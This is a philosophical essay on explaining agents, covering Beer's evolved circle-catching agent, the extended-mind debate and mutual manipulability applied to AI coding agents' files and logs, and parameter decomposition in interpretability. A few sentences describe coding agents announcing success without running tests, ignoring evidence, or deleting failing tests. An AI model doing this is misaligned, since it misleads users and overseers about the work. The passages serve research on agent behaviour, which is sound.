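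This describes a pattern without explaining what produces it. At the next level of explanation, Beer separated the agent from its environment by imagining the object held still at one point. With a constant input, the network settles into a steady state, which gives the agent a steady horizontal velocity. Beer calculated this velocity for every position of the object in the agent's field of view. The resulting map has regions where the agent would move towards the object or away from it, and a central region where it would stop.

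In a real drop the object keeps moving, so the network's steady state changes before the network can reach it. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia". It carries the agent past the midline each time, and the map then turns it back, which produces the sweeps. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, performance fell sharply. A circle ends up in the central region once the inertia has run out. For a diamond, the regions of avoidance are larger and reach higher, so they push the agent away before this can happen.

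At the lowest level, Beer traced the map to particular neurons. The central region exists because inhibition outweighs excitation when the middle five sensors, or all seven, detect the object. Some neurons mattered more than others. Removing interneuron 10 lowered the score for avoiding diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but it lowered the score for catching circles from 95.08% to 88.77%.

Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps in one direction. On the last sweep before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which stops the movement. Beer tested this explanation by disabling the connection from 12 to 9 just as a circle entered the central region. As expected, the agent overshot the circle. It then avoided the circle much as it would avoid a diamond.

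### Two readings of the result

Beer concludes from this that "in a very real sense" the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", because the difference arises only when the network is in its body and the object is falling. Another of Beer's experiments supports this conclusion better than that argument does. If the object stops falling at a height of 75, the agent centres on a circle and avoids a diamond, as usual, but if the object stops at a height of 50, the same network does the reverse. The statement "this network catches circles" is therefore true only in a world where circles fall at roughly the usual speed, and no inspection of the weights could reveal what that speed is.

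Yet Beer built the explanation by taking the system apart, writing that to get from describing the behaviour to explaining it, "we must decompose" the whole into its components and study how they interact. The map of steady velocities is an internal explanation, since it needs only the network's equations and chosen inputs. It becomes a coupled explanation when Beer adds the speed of the fall and the effect of the agent's movement on its own view. Van Gelder's equation for the governor similarly treats the engine's speed as given while describing the arms, although the arms help to determine that speed.

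Zednik (2011) therefore classes Beer's account as a mechanistic explanation, the same type that interpretability researchers look for in a network. The result of disabling the connection is hard to interpret in any other way, because Beer identified a part, said what it did and when, and correctly predicted what would happen without it.

Beer's analysis gives uneven support to the three claims that Thompson and Varela took from Clark. Dynamical mathematics proved as useful as they expected. Their doubts about dividing the system into parts are only partly justified. The plot that combines environment, body and network revealed the pattern, but Beer needed the ordinary boundary between agent and environment to explain it.

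Beer reports finding no circle detector, no corner detector and no combination of interneurons that stood for width. Fitzpatrick likewise found nothing to call a representation in the conventional sense in the agent analysed in detail. But every activation level in that agent correlated with the object's width. A probe would therefore have read the width from almost anywhere in the network, so a successful probe shows little about whether the agent uses that information. A footnote in Fitzpatrick describes another evolved agent in which one neuron's activation was high for diamonds and low for circles. Fitzpatrick would not call even this a representation unless something in the agent used it as one, but it is much closer to a diamond detector than anything Beer found. Because it appeared in the same kind of body doing the same task, we have to look inside a network to find out whether it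 contains something like this.

It is less clear how much the result shows about animals or people. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that Beer's models can correct mistaken assumptions about which behaviours require internal representations, and can also be genuinely explanatory. Beer is more cautious and calls the analysis an exercise for building intuition, not a serious model of categorical perception. The analysis also covers only one evolved agent, which in 2003 Beer had not yet compared with others that solved the same task. In a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer still described the whole system as the "proper unit of analysis" for behavioural mechanisms. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* argues that dynamical accounts help to explain how cognitive agents work but have not sufficiently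 addressed what makes something cognitive. A governor and a person are both dynamical systems, so a definition of cognition has to rest on something else.

### Clark's mistaken flush

Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, admires Beer's analysis but thinks it leaves out the difference between acting and judging. Clark imagines a child playing the circle-and-diamond task as a video game. The child may start a move, know at once that it is a mistake and be unable to stop. Similarly, someone may read and understand a "do not flush" sign on a broken toilet and flush it anyway. In such cases a person seems to have both a judgement and a conflicting bodily habit, and follows the habit. Beer's agent has no such division. It uses the same few neurons for everything, and an observer can only take its movements as its judgements.

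Clark has the same complaint about the switching test. Under this test, a decision has to be irreversible, but people often make a firm decision and later change their minds, sometimes without any new information. It would be odd to say that they had not decided the first time. The back-and-forth results could therefore come from an agent that changes its mind or from one that never makes a decision, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

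Describing everything in a single mathematical language makes it easy to plot a neuron's activity alongside the height of an object. The general worry is that it may also hide the difference between factors that affect what an agent does by affecting what it believes or remembers and factors that just push it off course. Clark suspects that we will need to talk about content again to explain agents that really do know circles from diamonds. Such explanations can still look outside the head, since Clark allows that someone might represent a number with their fingers or with pen and paper.

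In *Mind/body problems?*, De Pinedo and Noble argue that Beer does not go far enough. They take Beer to offer a choice between explaining knowledge by internal representations and giving up the concept. They reject this choice because they think knowledge can be a feature of the agent and its environment together. They also point out that Beer needs the description "catches circles and avoids diamonds" to make sense of the equations. Someone with only the equations would find it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to discover what the complexity was for. This point seems correct whatever one thinks of their view of the mind, and it applies to network weights as much as to differential equations.

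### Information and dynamics in one agent

Beer and Paul Williams returned to the question in 2015 with agents that had to remember an object's size. In each trial, an object called the cue fell while the agent watched without moving. A second object, the probe, then fell, and the agent had to catch or avoid it depending on whether it was larger or smaller than the cue. The cue was gone by then, so its size could affect the outcome only through some lasting change in the agent.

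They analysed the agents in two ways. One used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the cue's size C and a neuron's state N, it is:

I(C; N) = Σ p(c, n) log₂ [p(c, n) / (p(c) p(n))]

If large and small cues are equally common, a neuron that is always high after a large cue and low after a small one carries 1 bit of information about the cue. A neuron that is high half the time after either cue carries none. By calculating this amount for each neuron at each moment, Beer and Williams could track where the information about the cue went and which neurons still carried it when the probe arrived.

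In the other analysis, which was dynamical, Beer and Williams treated the sensor input at each moment as fixed and calculated the states towards which the network would move. Early in the probe's fall there was one such state. Later there were two, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance, and the trials divided between them. One neuron carried the most information about the relative size of the two objects at about the time the two groups of trials were furthest apart.

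Neither analysis could replace the other. Mutual information depends on how a neuron's state varies with the cue, so it is defined over many trials and can't explain why the agent caught one particular probe. A trajectory can help to explain that, but a single trajectory doesn't show how a neuron's state relates to cue size in general. The difference is similar to that between explaining a single output and explaining a disposition. In another talk with the same title, Beer calls information theory and dynamical systems theory "distinct mathematical lenses" for examining any system, and thinks it's a mistake to ask which approach is right.

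In a related study, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and to relearn it whenever the pairing was reversed. The simplest successful agent had three neurons. They recorded its state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, and found that these states formed clusters. They could summarise its normal behaviour as a finite-state machine, a standard kind of simple computer, though they add that this summary is not equivalent to the full dynamics. Even so, it is hard to maintain that a dynamical system and a computational one must be different things, especially as Beer's own definition of a dynamical system includes Turing machines.

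An AI agent also fits that definition, although its loop of separate steps looks more like the calculating device that van Gelder contrasted with the governor. It is therefore correct to call the agent a dynamical system, but this doesn't settle whether it has representations.

### Absent things and written plans

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had objected in 1994, in *Doing Without Representing?*, that the anti-representational camp's favourite examples were too easy. The governor is always connected to its engine, and the outfielder can see the ball. Some tasks are "representation-hungry", in their phrase, because they involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Light reflected from the beach can't guide a person who is planning next year's holiday, so something present must stand in for the beach.

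Beer accepts that this is partly true, since the falling object is always in view. But Beer argues that an agent's behaviour can depend on more than its immediate surroundings if it has some internal state that changes slowly enough. Such an agent can respond differently to the same stimulus, depending on its past. In the agents that remembered a cue, for example, information about an absent object persisted in the neurons and affected the agents' behaviour, though their task was far simpler than planning a holiday. Few people would call every internal state a representation, because all physical systems have internal states. Whether to call this persisting information a representation is partly a matter of definition.

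For AI agents that plan in text, the objection seems to succeed against the anti-representational part of the radical view. Suppose a coding agent begins a task by writing a list that ends with "check the links in the new page". The page doesn't exist yet, but the sentence stands for it in the ordinary sense, and the user could read the list and object to it. If someone changed "new page" to "old page", the agent would probably check something else. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning would probably make little difference. Chemero's test was whether talk of representation adds anything to a description that does without it, which here would describe only strings of tokens leading to other strings. Talk of representation does add something, because it groups together the many wordings that have the same effect.

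However, the representation in this example is in the context, which the scaffold stores and returns to the network. Beer's agent carries its past in the states of its neurons, whereas a plan that a language model makes at one step can affect a later step only if the scaffold keeps it or the agent has stored it in the environment. If the scaffold shortens the history and drops the last item, the agent may never check the links. The objection from absent things therefore does not support explaining agents by their weights alone. If anything, it is another reason to cite the scaffold, and Clark already allowed for this in his remark about pen and paper. Whether a written plan is part of the agent's thinking or only influences it is a separate question, which depends on the difference between coupling and constitution.

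The sentence also has no effect until the network processes it. To respond correctly to "the new page", the network may need internal states that stand for the page, and researchers have reported representations in the activations of language-model agents. The network could also plan within a single pass, before any of the plan appears as text. So placing all the representations in the surroundings isn't enough to defend the radical view's claim about them.

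Text gives these agents something like the gap between judgement and action that Clark found missing in Beer's agent. An agent can write that it should run the tests and then announce success without running them. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often gathered evidence and then ignored it. But the written sentence may not reflect what the agent judged, because the network may have produced it for reasons unconnected with what it did next. An investigator could check this with a test modelled on Beer's mid-fall switch. They could alter the plan in the context after the second step of one run, after the third step of a fresh run, and so on, and see when the later actions follow the altered plan. If they never do, and nothing else in the context repeats the original plan, the plan was probably not guiding those actions.

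## Deciding whether tools and notes are part of the agent

If altering a coding agent's written plan changes what the agent does next, the plan was guiding its actions, but that doesn't by itself show that the plan is part of the agent. A road sign also guides a driver without being part of the driver. Philosophers have argued since the late 1990s about whether a notebook can be part of the person who uses it, and their answers bear on an AI agent's files and tools.

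### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that we should call a process cognitive wherever it happens if we would readily call it cognitive in the head.

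Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a physically identical twin of Otto whose notebook says 51st Street. The twin walks there, so on their view the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their heads differs.

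Someone could object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about where the museum is when he reads the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every useful object as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and wrote it down because he accepted it at the time. The internet would usually fail several of these conditions. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and they accept that some borderline cases have no definite answer.

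A language model is in Otto's position for anything it learns during a task, since it keeps new facts only in its context or in files. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a language model with the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. How well an agent's to-do file meets Otto's conditions depends on the scaffold. The file is as available as Otto's notebook if the scaffold puts it into every context, but less so if the network has to request it, because the network may not do so. A researcher could test whether the agent trusts the file by planting a false entry and seeing whether the agent acts on it or checks it first.

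### The pencil that thinks

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this argument confuses being connected to something with being part of it, a mistake they call the "coupling-constitution fallacy". For example, the nerves that lead into a muscle are coupled to it but aren't part of it. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which Clark explains that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they add that a spinning bowling ball knocks down the pins by interacting with the lane, but the spinning doesn't extend into the lane.

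They also reject a version of the argument that appeals to systems. Even if Otto and his notebook together form a cognitive system, it doesn't follow that the notebook does any thinking, because not every component of a system does what the system does. For example, a volume control is part of a sound system, but the speakers make the sound.

Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is cognitive depends on its own nature. They propose that cognitive processes involve content that doesn't derive from convention. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning because English speakers use them in certain ways, whereas Adams and Aizawa think a thought about the museum has its meaning independently of any such agreement. They also expect cognitive processes to follow distinctive laws, such as those that govern human memory, which notebooks don't follow. They admit that psychology has no well-established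 theory of what cognition is. They also accept that cognition could extend outside the brain. Artificial cells in the retina might one day be part of someone's perception, but they don't think today's ordinary tools extend cognition in this way.

Clark replied, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, that it would be just as silly to say that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral because it was coupled to the monkey. The neuron doesn't think, but it is still part of what the monkey sees with. Clark asks when something becomes part of a larger cognitive system, and the part doesn't need to be cognitive by itself. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have seen, so that they can read them later. The stored words have only conventional meanings, yet we would surely count the store as part of a Martian's memory.

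This is a good answer to the joke about the pencil. The sound system example even helps Clark, since the volume control is part of the system although it makes no sound. But Clark and Chalmers had also made the stronger claim that the external object was part of the cognitive *process*, and the example doesn't support that, because the sound isn't produced in the volume control.

Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, thinks supporters of the extended mind should accept the charge that they infer what is part of a cognitive system from what is coupled to it. In her view, once we stop assuming that the individual is the right unit, coupling is our best guide to what the system includes, so this inference is what their theory proposes, not a mistake. Piredda also warns against defining memory by the details of human memory, because this could exclude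 animals whose memories work differently, a concern that would matter for AI agents too. However, almost everything is coupled to something, so her view still needs a way to say which couplings make something part of the system.

Adams and Aizawa say that digital computers process information without being cognitive processors. If they are right about an AI agent's network as well, connecting the network to a file can't make the file part of a mind, because there is no mind to begin with. We can still ask, without a theory of cognition, whether the file is part of the system that carries out the task.

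### Two agents with one neuron each

Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, doubts that causes and parts are as separate as the objection supposes. We usually think of constitution as holding at a single moment, as when bricks make up a wall. Kirchhoff argues that when the elements of a system continually affect one another, a causal influence can also be a form of constitution. In a conversation, for example, each remark helps to cause the next and is also part of the conversation. But not every cause is a part, since a slammed door can change a conversation without belonging to it.

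Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, tried to answer the objection with a simulation. Two identical round agents move on an empty plane. Each makes a constant sound, hears the other through two sensors and has two motors. An evolutionary algorithm favoured agents that approached each other quickly and stayed close. The agents started with three neurons each. Froese and colleagues removed two of these, one at a time, and evolved the agents a little further after each removal. The agents could still do the task with the one remaining neuron, which drives one motor while the other runs at a constant speed.

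The neuron follows the same kind of equation as the neurons in Beer's agent, so if its input is constant, its rate of change depends only on its present state. An isolated neuron of this kind can't oscillate, because its state would have to rise through some value and later fall back through it, and the equation always gives the same direction of change at that value. For smooth systems in general, a repeating cycle requires at least two dimensions. Chaos, in which a system never exactly repeats itself and tiny differences in its starting state grow, requires at least three.

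When the two agents interacted, they spiralled towards each other and collided, and their neurons oscillated without settling into an exact cycle. Froese and colleagues calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly nearly identical states move apart. It was 0.091 for a neuron in the interacting pair, a sign of mild chaos. In isolation, the same neuron soon settled at a fixed value, and its exponent was −0.414. The oscillation also depended on the agents' bodies colliding. When the simulated agents could pass through each other, they came to rest with their centres in the same place and their neurons stopped oscillating.

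The neuron alone can't explain this activity, but that doesn't make the other agent part of the same system, because almost any varying input can make a single neuron oscillate. In earlier work, Beer had made a two-neuron network chaotic by feeding it a regular wave. Froese and colleagues don't count the wave as part of that system, since nothing the network did affected it. Mathematically, the wave was an external parameter, not a variable of the system. For them, a process belongs to a system only if it supports at least one other process in the system and depends on at least one. The two agents meet this condition because each one's movements change what the other hears.

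The argument for parthood therefore rests more on mutual dependence than on chaos, and Adams and Aizawa give a counterexample. In an engine with a Watt governor, the burning of fuel and the turning of the governor's arms affect each other, but the burning doesn't extend beyond the engine. Froese and colleagues could answer that both processes belong to the governed engine. As with the sound system, one side may be answering a question about a process and the other a question about the system in which it takes place.

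### Mutual manipulability

In 2012 David Kaplan suggested that experiments could help settle such cases. He took the idea from Carl Craver's work on how neuroscientists identify the working parts of a mechanism. They interfere with a candidate part to see whether the behaviour changes, and trigger the behaviour to see whether the part changes. If both changes occur, the part and the behaviour are mutually manipulable.

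With φ for the state of the candidate part and Ψ for the behaviour, the two conditions are:

- **Changing the part changes the behaviour:** when an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, Ψ takes a value, or a set of probabilities, that depends on φ₁.
- **Engaging the behaviour changes the part:** when an ideal intervention sets Ψ to Ψ₁, φ takes a value, or a set of probabilities, that depends on Ψ₁.

An ideal intervention affects the outcome only by way of the thing it targets, as in a well-controlled experiment.

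*Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the test with fish, some of which seem to get extra thrust from vortices in the water. To find out whether the vortices are part of the mechanism that propels the fish, researchers filmed fish swimming and measured their wakes. Black surfperch produced rings of water directed downstream, which are good for thrust, while bluegill sunfish tended to produce sideways rings, which are not. Swimming therefore changes the vortices, which meets the second condition. To test the first condition, other researchers created vortices and found that fish used their muscles less while swimming just as steadily. This evidence is a little weaker because the vortices weren't the fish's own wake.

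In papers published in 2016 and 2017, Baumgartner, Gebharter and Wilutzky objected that the second experiment can never be ideal. A fish's propulsion consists of what its muscles, its fins and perhaps the vortices are doing, so nobody can change the propulsion without directly changing some of these at the same time. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it directly affects more than its target. The objection applies to neurons as much as to vortices, so if it is right, the test cannot identify parts either inside or outside the head.

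*Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) revised the test in response, and Gillett and colleagues defend the new version. The new version describes a behaviour by its usual input and output. In the second experiment, the researcher supplies the input, checks that the output follows, and looks for a change in the candidate part along the way, so nobody has to act on the whole behaviour at once. A part is then something that lies causally between the input and the output.

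Gillett and colleagues apply this to an experiment from 1995 in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. The input was the instructions and the starting pattern, and the output was the copying. Eye-tracking showed that people often looked at the pattern once before picking up a block and again before placing it. They seemed to take the colour from the first look and the position from the second, instead of memorising several blocks at a time. When people had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, copying took about three times as long, although the pattern was still easy to see. Both conditions hold, so the eye movements count as part of how people do the task.

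*Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revision removes the incoherence only by turning constitution into causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, make a similar objection and add that the new account gives no way to identify things that are not parts. These problems are serious for a theory of constitution, but they matter less to someone investigating an AI agent, who mainly wants to know what lies on the causal path from a request to a result.

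Two limits of the test matter to the investigator. Passing it is sufficient evidence that something is a working part, but a working part can still fail it. The test also applies only to things that are already within the system in space and time. Gillett and colleagues deny that this begs the question, since many things inside a system contribute nothing to what it does. Even so, someone has to decide where to look for parts before applying the test.

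### A to-do file, a log and a connection

Suppose a user gives a coding agent a job with five items. The input is the user's request and the output is the finished job. Let the system initially include everything the run uses on the computer, plus the computer's internet connection. The network keeps a to-do file, which the scaffold shows it at each step. The scaffold also writes every action to a log that nothing reads during the run. The agent downloads software over the internet connection. The table lists the experiments and their expected results.

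| Candidate | Experiment on the candidate | Experiment on the work | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do file | Delete an unfinished item partway through the job | Start the job and compare the file before, during and after successful runs | The agent often skips the item, and the file changes as work proceeds, so the file passes |
| Passive log | Blank the log or switch it off | Start the job and see whether the log grows | The log grows but the work doesn't change, so the log fails the first condition |
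| Network connection | Cut the connection in some runs | Start the job and check whether the connection's availability and speed change | The work suffers but the connection stays the same, so it fails the second condition |

In the file experiment, the agent may still do the deleted item even if it normally relies on the file, because the context may contain the command that created the list or the original request may name all five items. The researcher therefore has to remove those copies as well. Some control runs should rewrite the file without changing its content, in case the agent reacts to the editing itself. Because the network's outputs vary, the researcher should compare how often the agent does the item over many runs with and without the deletion.

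Excluding the log from the agent depends on finding no effect, so the experiment must be sensitive enough to detect one. The researcher also has to check that nothing reads the log indirectly. A scaffold might use it to detect repeated tool calls, or a supervisor might watch it and interrupt the agent. In either case the log is not passive. Passing the test isn't necessary for being part of the agent, so failing it doesn't strictly prove that the log is not a part. But if many careful attempts find no effect, there is little reason to include it.

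For the connection, the result depends largely on what the researcher measures. The connection's availability stays the same while the agent works, so in Froese and colleagues' terms it is a parameter. The traffic over the connection would meet both conditions, because the agent's requests change the traffic and blocking the traffic changes what the agent does. The test therefore classifies a particular property of the connection rather than the connection itself.

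The test also counts more things as part of the agent than most people would want. The program that the agent is repairing passes as easily as the to-do file, because the agent changes the code and the code affects what the agent does next. Beate Krickel raised this problem about the copying experiment, in which arm movements seem to pass along with eye movements. Krickel proposed counting only what is involved in every way of testing the ability. This rule excludes arm movements, because people could report the pattern aloud instead, but it keeps eye movements, because people would still have to look at the pattern.

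To apply Krickel's rule to the agent, the investigator must name an ability. If the ability is keeping track of unfinished work, the to-do file has a role whether the job is repairing code or writing a report, while the code has a role only in repairs. The file therefore counts as a part but the code does not, as most people would expect. However, the same network might keep track of its work in another scaffold that has no to-do file. In that case, the file counts as a part only if the investigator is asking about this network's ability in this scaffold.

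### Whether there is an autonomous agent

These experiments take for granted that there is an agent for the file to be part of. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt this, at least if "agent" means what it means for living things. Their view comes from embodied theories of mind, and it sets three conditions for autonomous agency. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all of them:

- **Individuality:** its metabolism produces the materials it consists of, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
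- **Normativity:** because it has to maintain itself, some things are good or bad for it, such as nutrients and poisons.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it changes its relation to its surroundings by its own movement, in line with those needs, and so is the source of what it does.

People meet the conditions through their habits and projects as well as their metabolism. When a nurse moves a patient in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but isn't its source, so the movement is not the patient's action.

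According to Barandiaran and Almendros, language models fail the first condition because people build and maintain them, and the models' own activity doesn't affect them. They fail the second because their goals come from training objectives that others chose, and nothing is at stake for them if they don't achieve those goals. They partly meet the third. A model responds to a prompt, but when it receives its own earlier outputs as input, it has some influence over what it does next. Memory, planning and tools increase this influence. So a to-do file can bring a model closer to meeting the third condition, but not the other two.

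Barandiaran and Almendros base their conclusion about norms partly on the observation that models don't notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This argument is weak for current coding agents, which often correct an error after a failed test without another message from the user, although one could call the test result a prompt. Their stronger argument is about where goals come from, and better performance doesn't answer it. They also recognise that language models can count as agents under theories that define the mind by information processing. Engineers' use of the word "agent", as in "coding agent", doesn't depend on their conditions for agency.

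The radical embodied view is harder to apply to AI. An organism keeps itself separate from its surroundings, which gives a reason to draw its boundary in a particular place, but a language model has no such boundary. Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult to say whether the system is the text being processed, the fixed operations that process it or the hardware underneath. It may be reasonable for a company assessing security to include the scaffold's permissions in "the agent", and for a researcher comparing two models to leave them out.

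### Explaining with causes that aren't parts

Even if an agent's boundary is partly a matter of choice, explanations of its behaviour mostly don't depend on where we draw it. Clark and Chalmers would agree with Adams and Aizawa that Otto's twin went to 51st Street because of what was written in his notebook, and that correcting the entry would have sent him to 53rd. Adams and Aizawa accept that written information affects people's decisions and that scientists should study how people interact with their tools, but they treat this as separate from the question of where cognition takes place.

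Something can also explain the coding agent's behaviour without being part of the agent. The availability of the connection failed the test for being a part, but if the connection dropped during a download and the agent gave up, any explanation of the unfinished job must include that. Nor does being a part guarantee that something explains the outcome. If the to-do file had the same contents throughout a successful run and a failed one, it can't explain why the runs ended differently. And if the agent skipped an item because someone deleted it from the file, we can cite the deletion in a coupled explanation without deciding whether the file is part of the agent.

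Clark and Chalmers offer an argument that might connect the two questions. They say that one could always explain a Scrabble player's choice of word by internal processes and a long series of inputs and actions, but that this explanation would be needlessly complex if moving the tiles was part of the thinking. They may be right about the complexity, but one can avoid it by citing the moving of the tiles as a cause, without deciding whether it was also part of the thinking.

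"The Extended Mind" also argues that mentioning the notebook adds an unnecessary step to an explanation of what Otto does, and this point is harder to set aside. If the notebook is part of Otto, we can say what he believed and leave the notebook out. For AI agents, this shortcut can hide what an investigator needs to know. Suppose we say that an agent released a program because it believed the tests had passed. The network may have misread the results, the scaffold may have dropped them when it shortened the history, or another program may have changed the agent's notes. Each fault needs a different repair, so the investigator has to examine the notes separately even if they are part of the agent. Likewise, if Inga began to forget addresses, a neurologist would have to examine her brain and not just ask what she believed.

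## What the weights show before the agent is run

The weights are the easiest part of an agent to study separately, because anyone who has the file can examine them without a user, a scaffold or a computer for the agent to act on. They determine how the network would respond to any context, so researchers have tried several ways to extract this information. Nearly all of these methods have also needed some information about inputs.

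### Too many contexts to treat alike

Suppose a network has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and receives a context of 1,000 tokens. Each position can hold any token in the vocabulary, so there are 150,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, or about 10⁵¹⁷⁶. Coding agents often work with far longer contexts.

Almost all of these contexts are strings of unrelated tokens that no user or scaffold would produce. If the network would delete a failing test in one possible context in a million, that is still 10 to the power 5,170 contexts, but this count doesn't show whether any of them will arise. To say what the network usually does, an investigator also needs the probability of each possible input (the input distribution), which the weights don't contain.

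Some claims cover every input and so need no distribution, such as the claim that the network never produces a particular token. These claims are hard to establish for a large network, so researchers usually run it on a sample of inputs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a 2024 paper on estimating what networks do, describes two weaknesses of sampling. Conclusions about one input distribution may not hold for another, and it may take about 1/p samples to detect a behaviour that occurs with probability p. A test of 10,000 contexts would have a 1% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in a million. This is a good reason to study the weights, which contain whatever produces the rare behaviour even if no test triggers it.

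### Splitting the weights into parts

A network's weights are large tables of numbers with no labelled parts. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into several vectors of the same length that add up to the original. Ideally, each corresponds to one mechanism. Training creates mechanisms by adjusting the weight vector, which is the reason to look for them there.

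*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this first method picks out the components with the most influence on each batch of examples, and adjusts the split so that each example needs only a few. But every component is as large as the whole network, which takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller subcomponents, each belonging to a single weight matrix. A matrix W then becomes a sum:

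W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

When activations x arrive, the first subcomponent adds (v₁ · x)u₁ to the output. The dot product v₁ · x measures how far x points in the direction v₁, and this determines how much of u₁ is added. If x is at right angles to v₁, the subcomponent adds nothing.

Both of these papers worked mainly with toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model, although a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each token, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is, as a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged. To check this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

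m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1, and it penalises any change in the output. It uses random values of r and also values chosen to do as much damage as possible. Another penalty keeps the importance values low, so that the decomposition relies on few subcomponents at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Someone could invent a separate subcomponent for each training example, designed to reproduce the model's output on that example. Each example would need only one subcomponent and the match would be perfect, but the result would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Turning on some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents reveals this, because they interfere with the output.

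The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Many had recognisable roles. One pair made several attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix did not. In another test, given the text "< u , v", the model assigned a 55% probability to a closing bracket. Removing two subcomponents cut this to under 5%.

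These descriptions leave out much of what the model learned. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with some importance at each token, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. Removing subcomponents rated unimportant could also change the output drastically if an optimiser had enough steps to find the worst combination. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an optimiser can add up many tiny effects that would normally cancel, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

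They also edited the model by hand. Several subcomponents responded to the first character of an emoticon, and they changed the output of one so that the model would complete ":" as the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and the side effects, and the researchers say they picked an example that looked easy. Still, they could tell from the decomposition what to change, which is a stronger test of the decomposition than giving each subcomponent a plausible label.

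The edit also shows why an analysis of weights can need data. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves uvᵀ unchanged, so the sign of what a subcomponent writes depends on whether v · x is positive or negative. For the emoticon subcomponent it was negative, so the researchers had to write the opposite of the direction for "o". Someone with only the weights could easily have made "o" less likely instead. The same problem affects their "static" measure of how strongly two attention subcomponents interact, which uses only weights except that they "cheat slightly" by importing the average sign of each subcomponent's activation on real text.

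The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds subcomponents by running the model on text, so its results depend on which text is used. One comment in the paper's online discussion explains that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token, because it tells circuits apart partly by when the model uses them. If the text contained no emoticons, the method would have little basis for separating the emoticon subcomponents from the rest. The result is therefore an internal explanation.

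Model size may be less of an obstacle than it was. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. Qwen-3-8b is about 120 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. But this method also needs data, and used 2 billion tokens.

### Networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to design networks whose weights researchers can read more directly. In a standard language model, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each result, which makes it hard to work out the overall effect from the weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) makes the case for a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear results together instead:

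g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. The paper presents this as an alternative to methods that extract features from activations over a dataset, because it is unclear how well those features generalize to other data.

As a small example, suppose one output of a bilinear layer is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). This equals x₁² − x₂², so the output rises with the size of x₁ and falls with the size of x₂, whatever their signs. An eigendecomposition gives a similar formula for any output of any bilinear layer:

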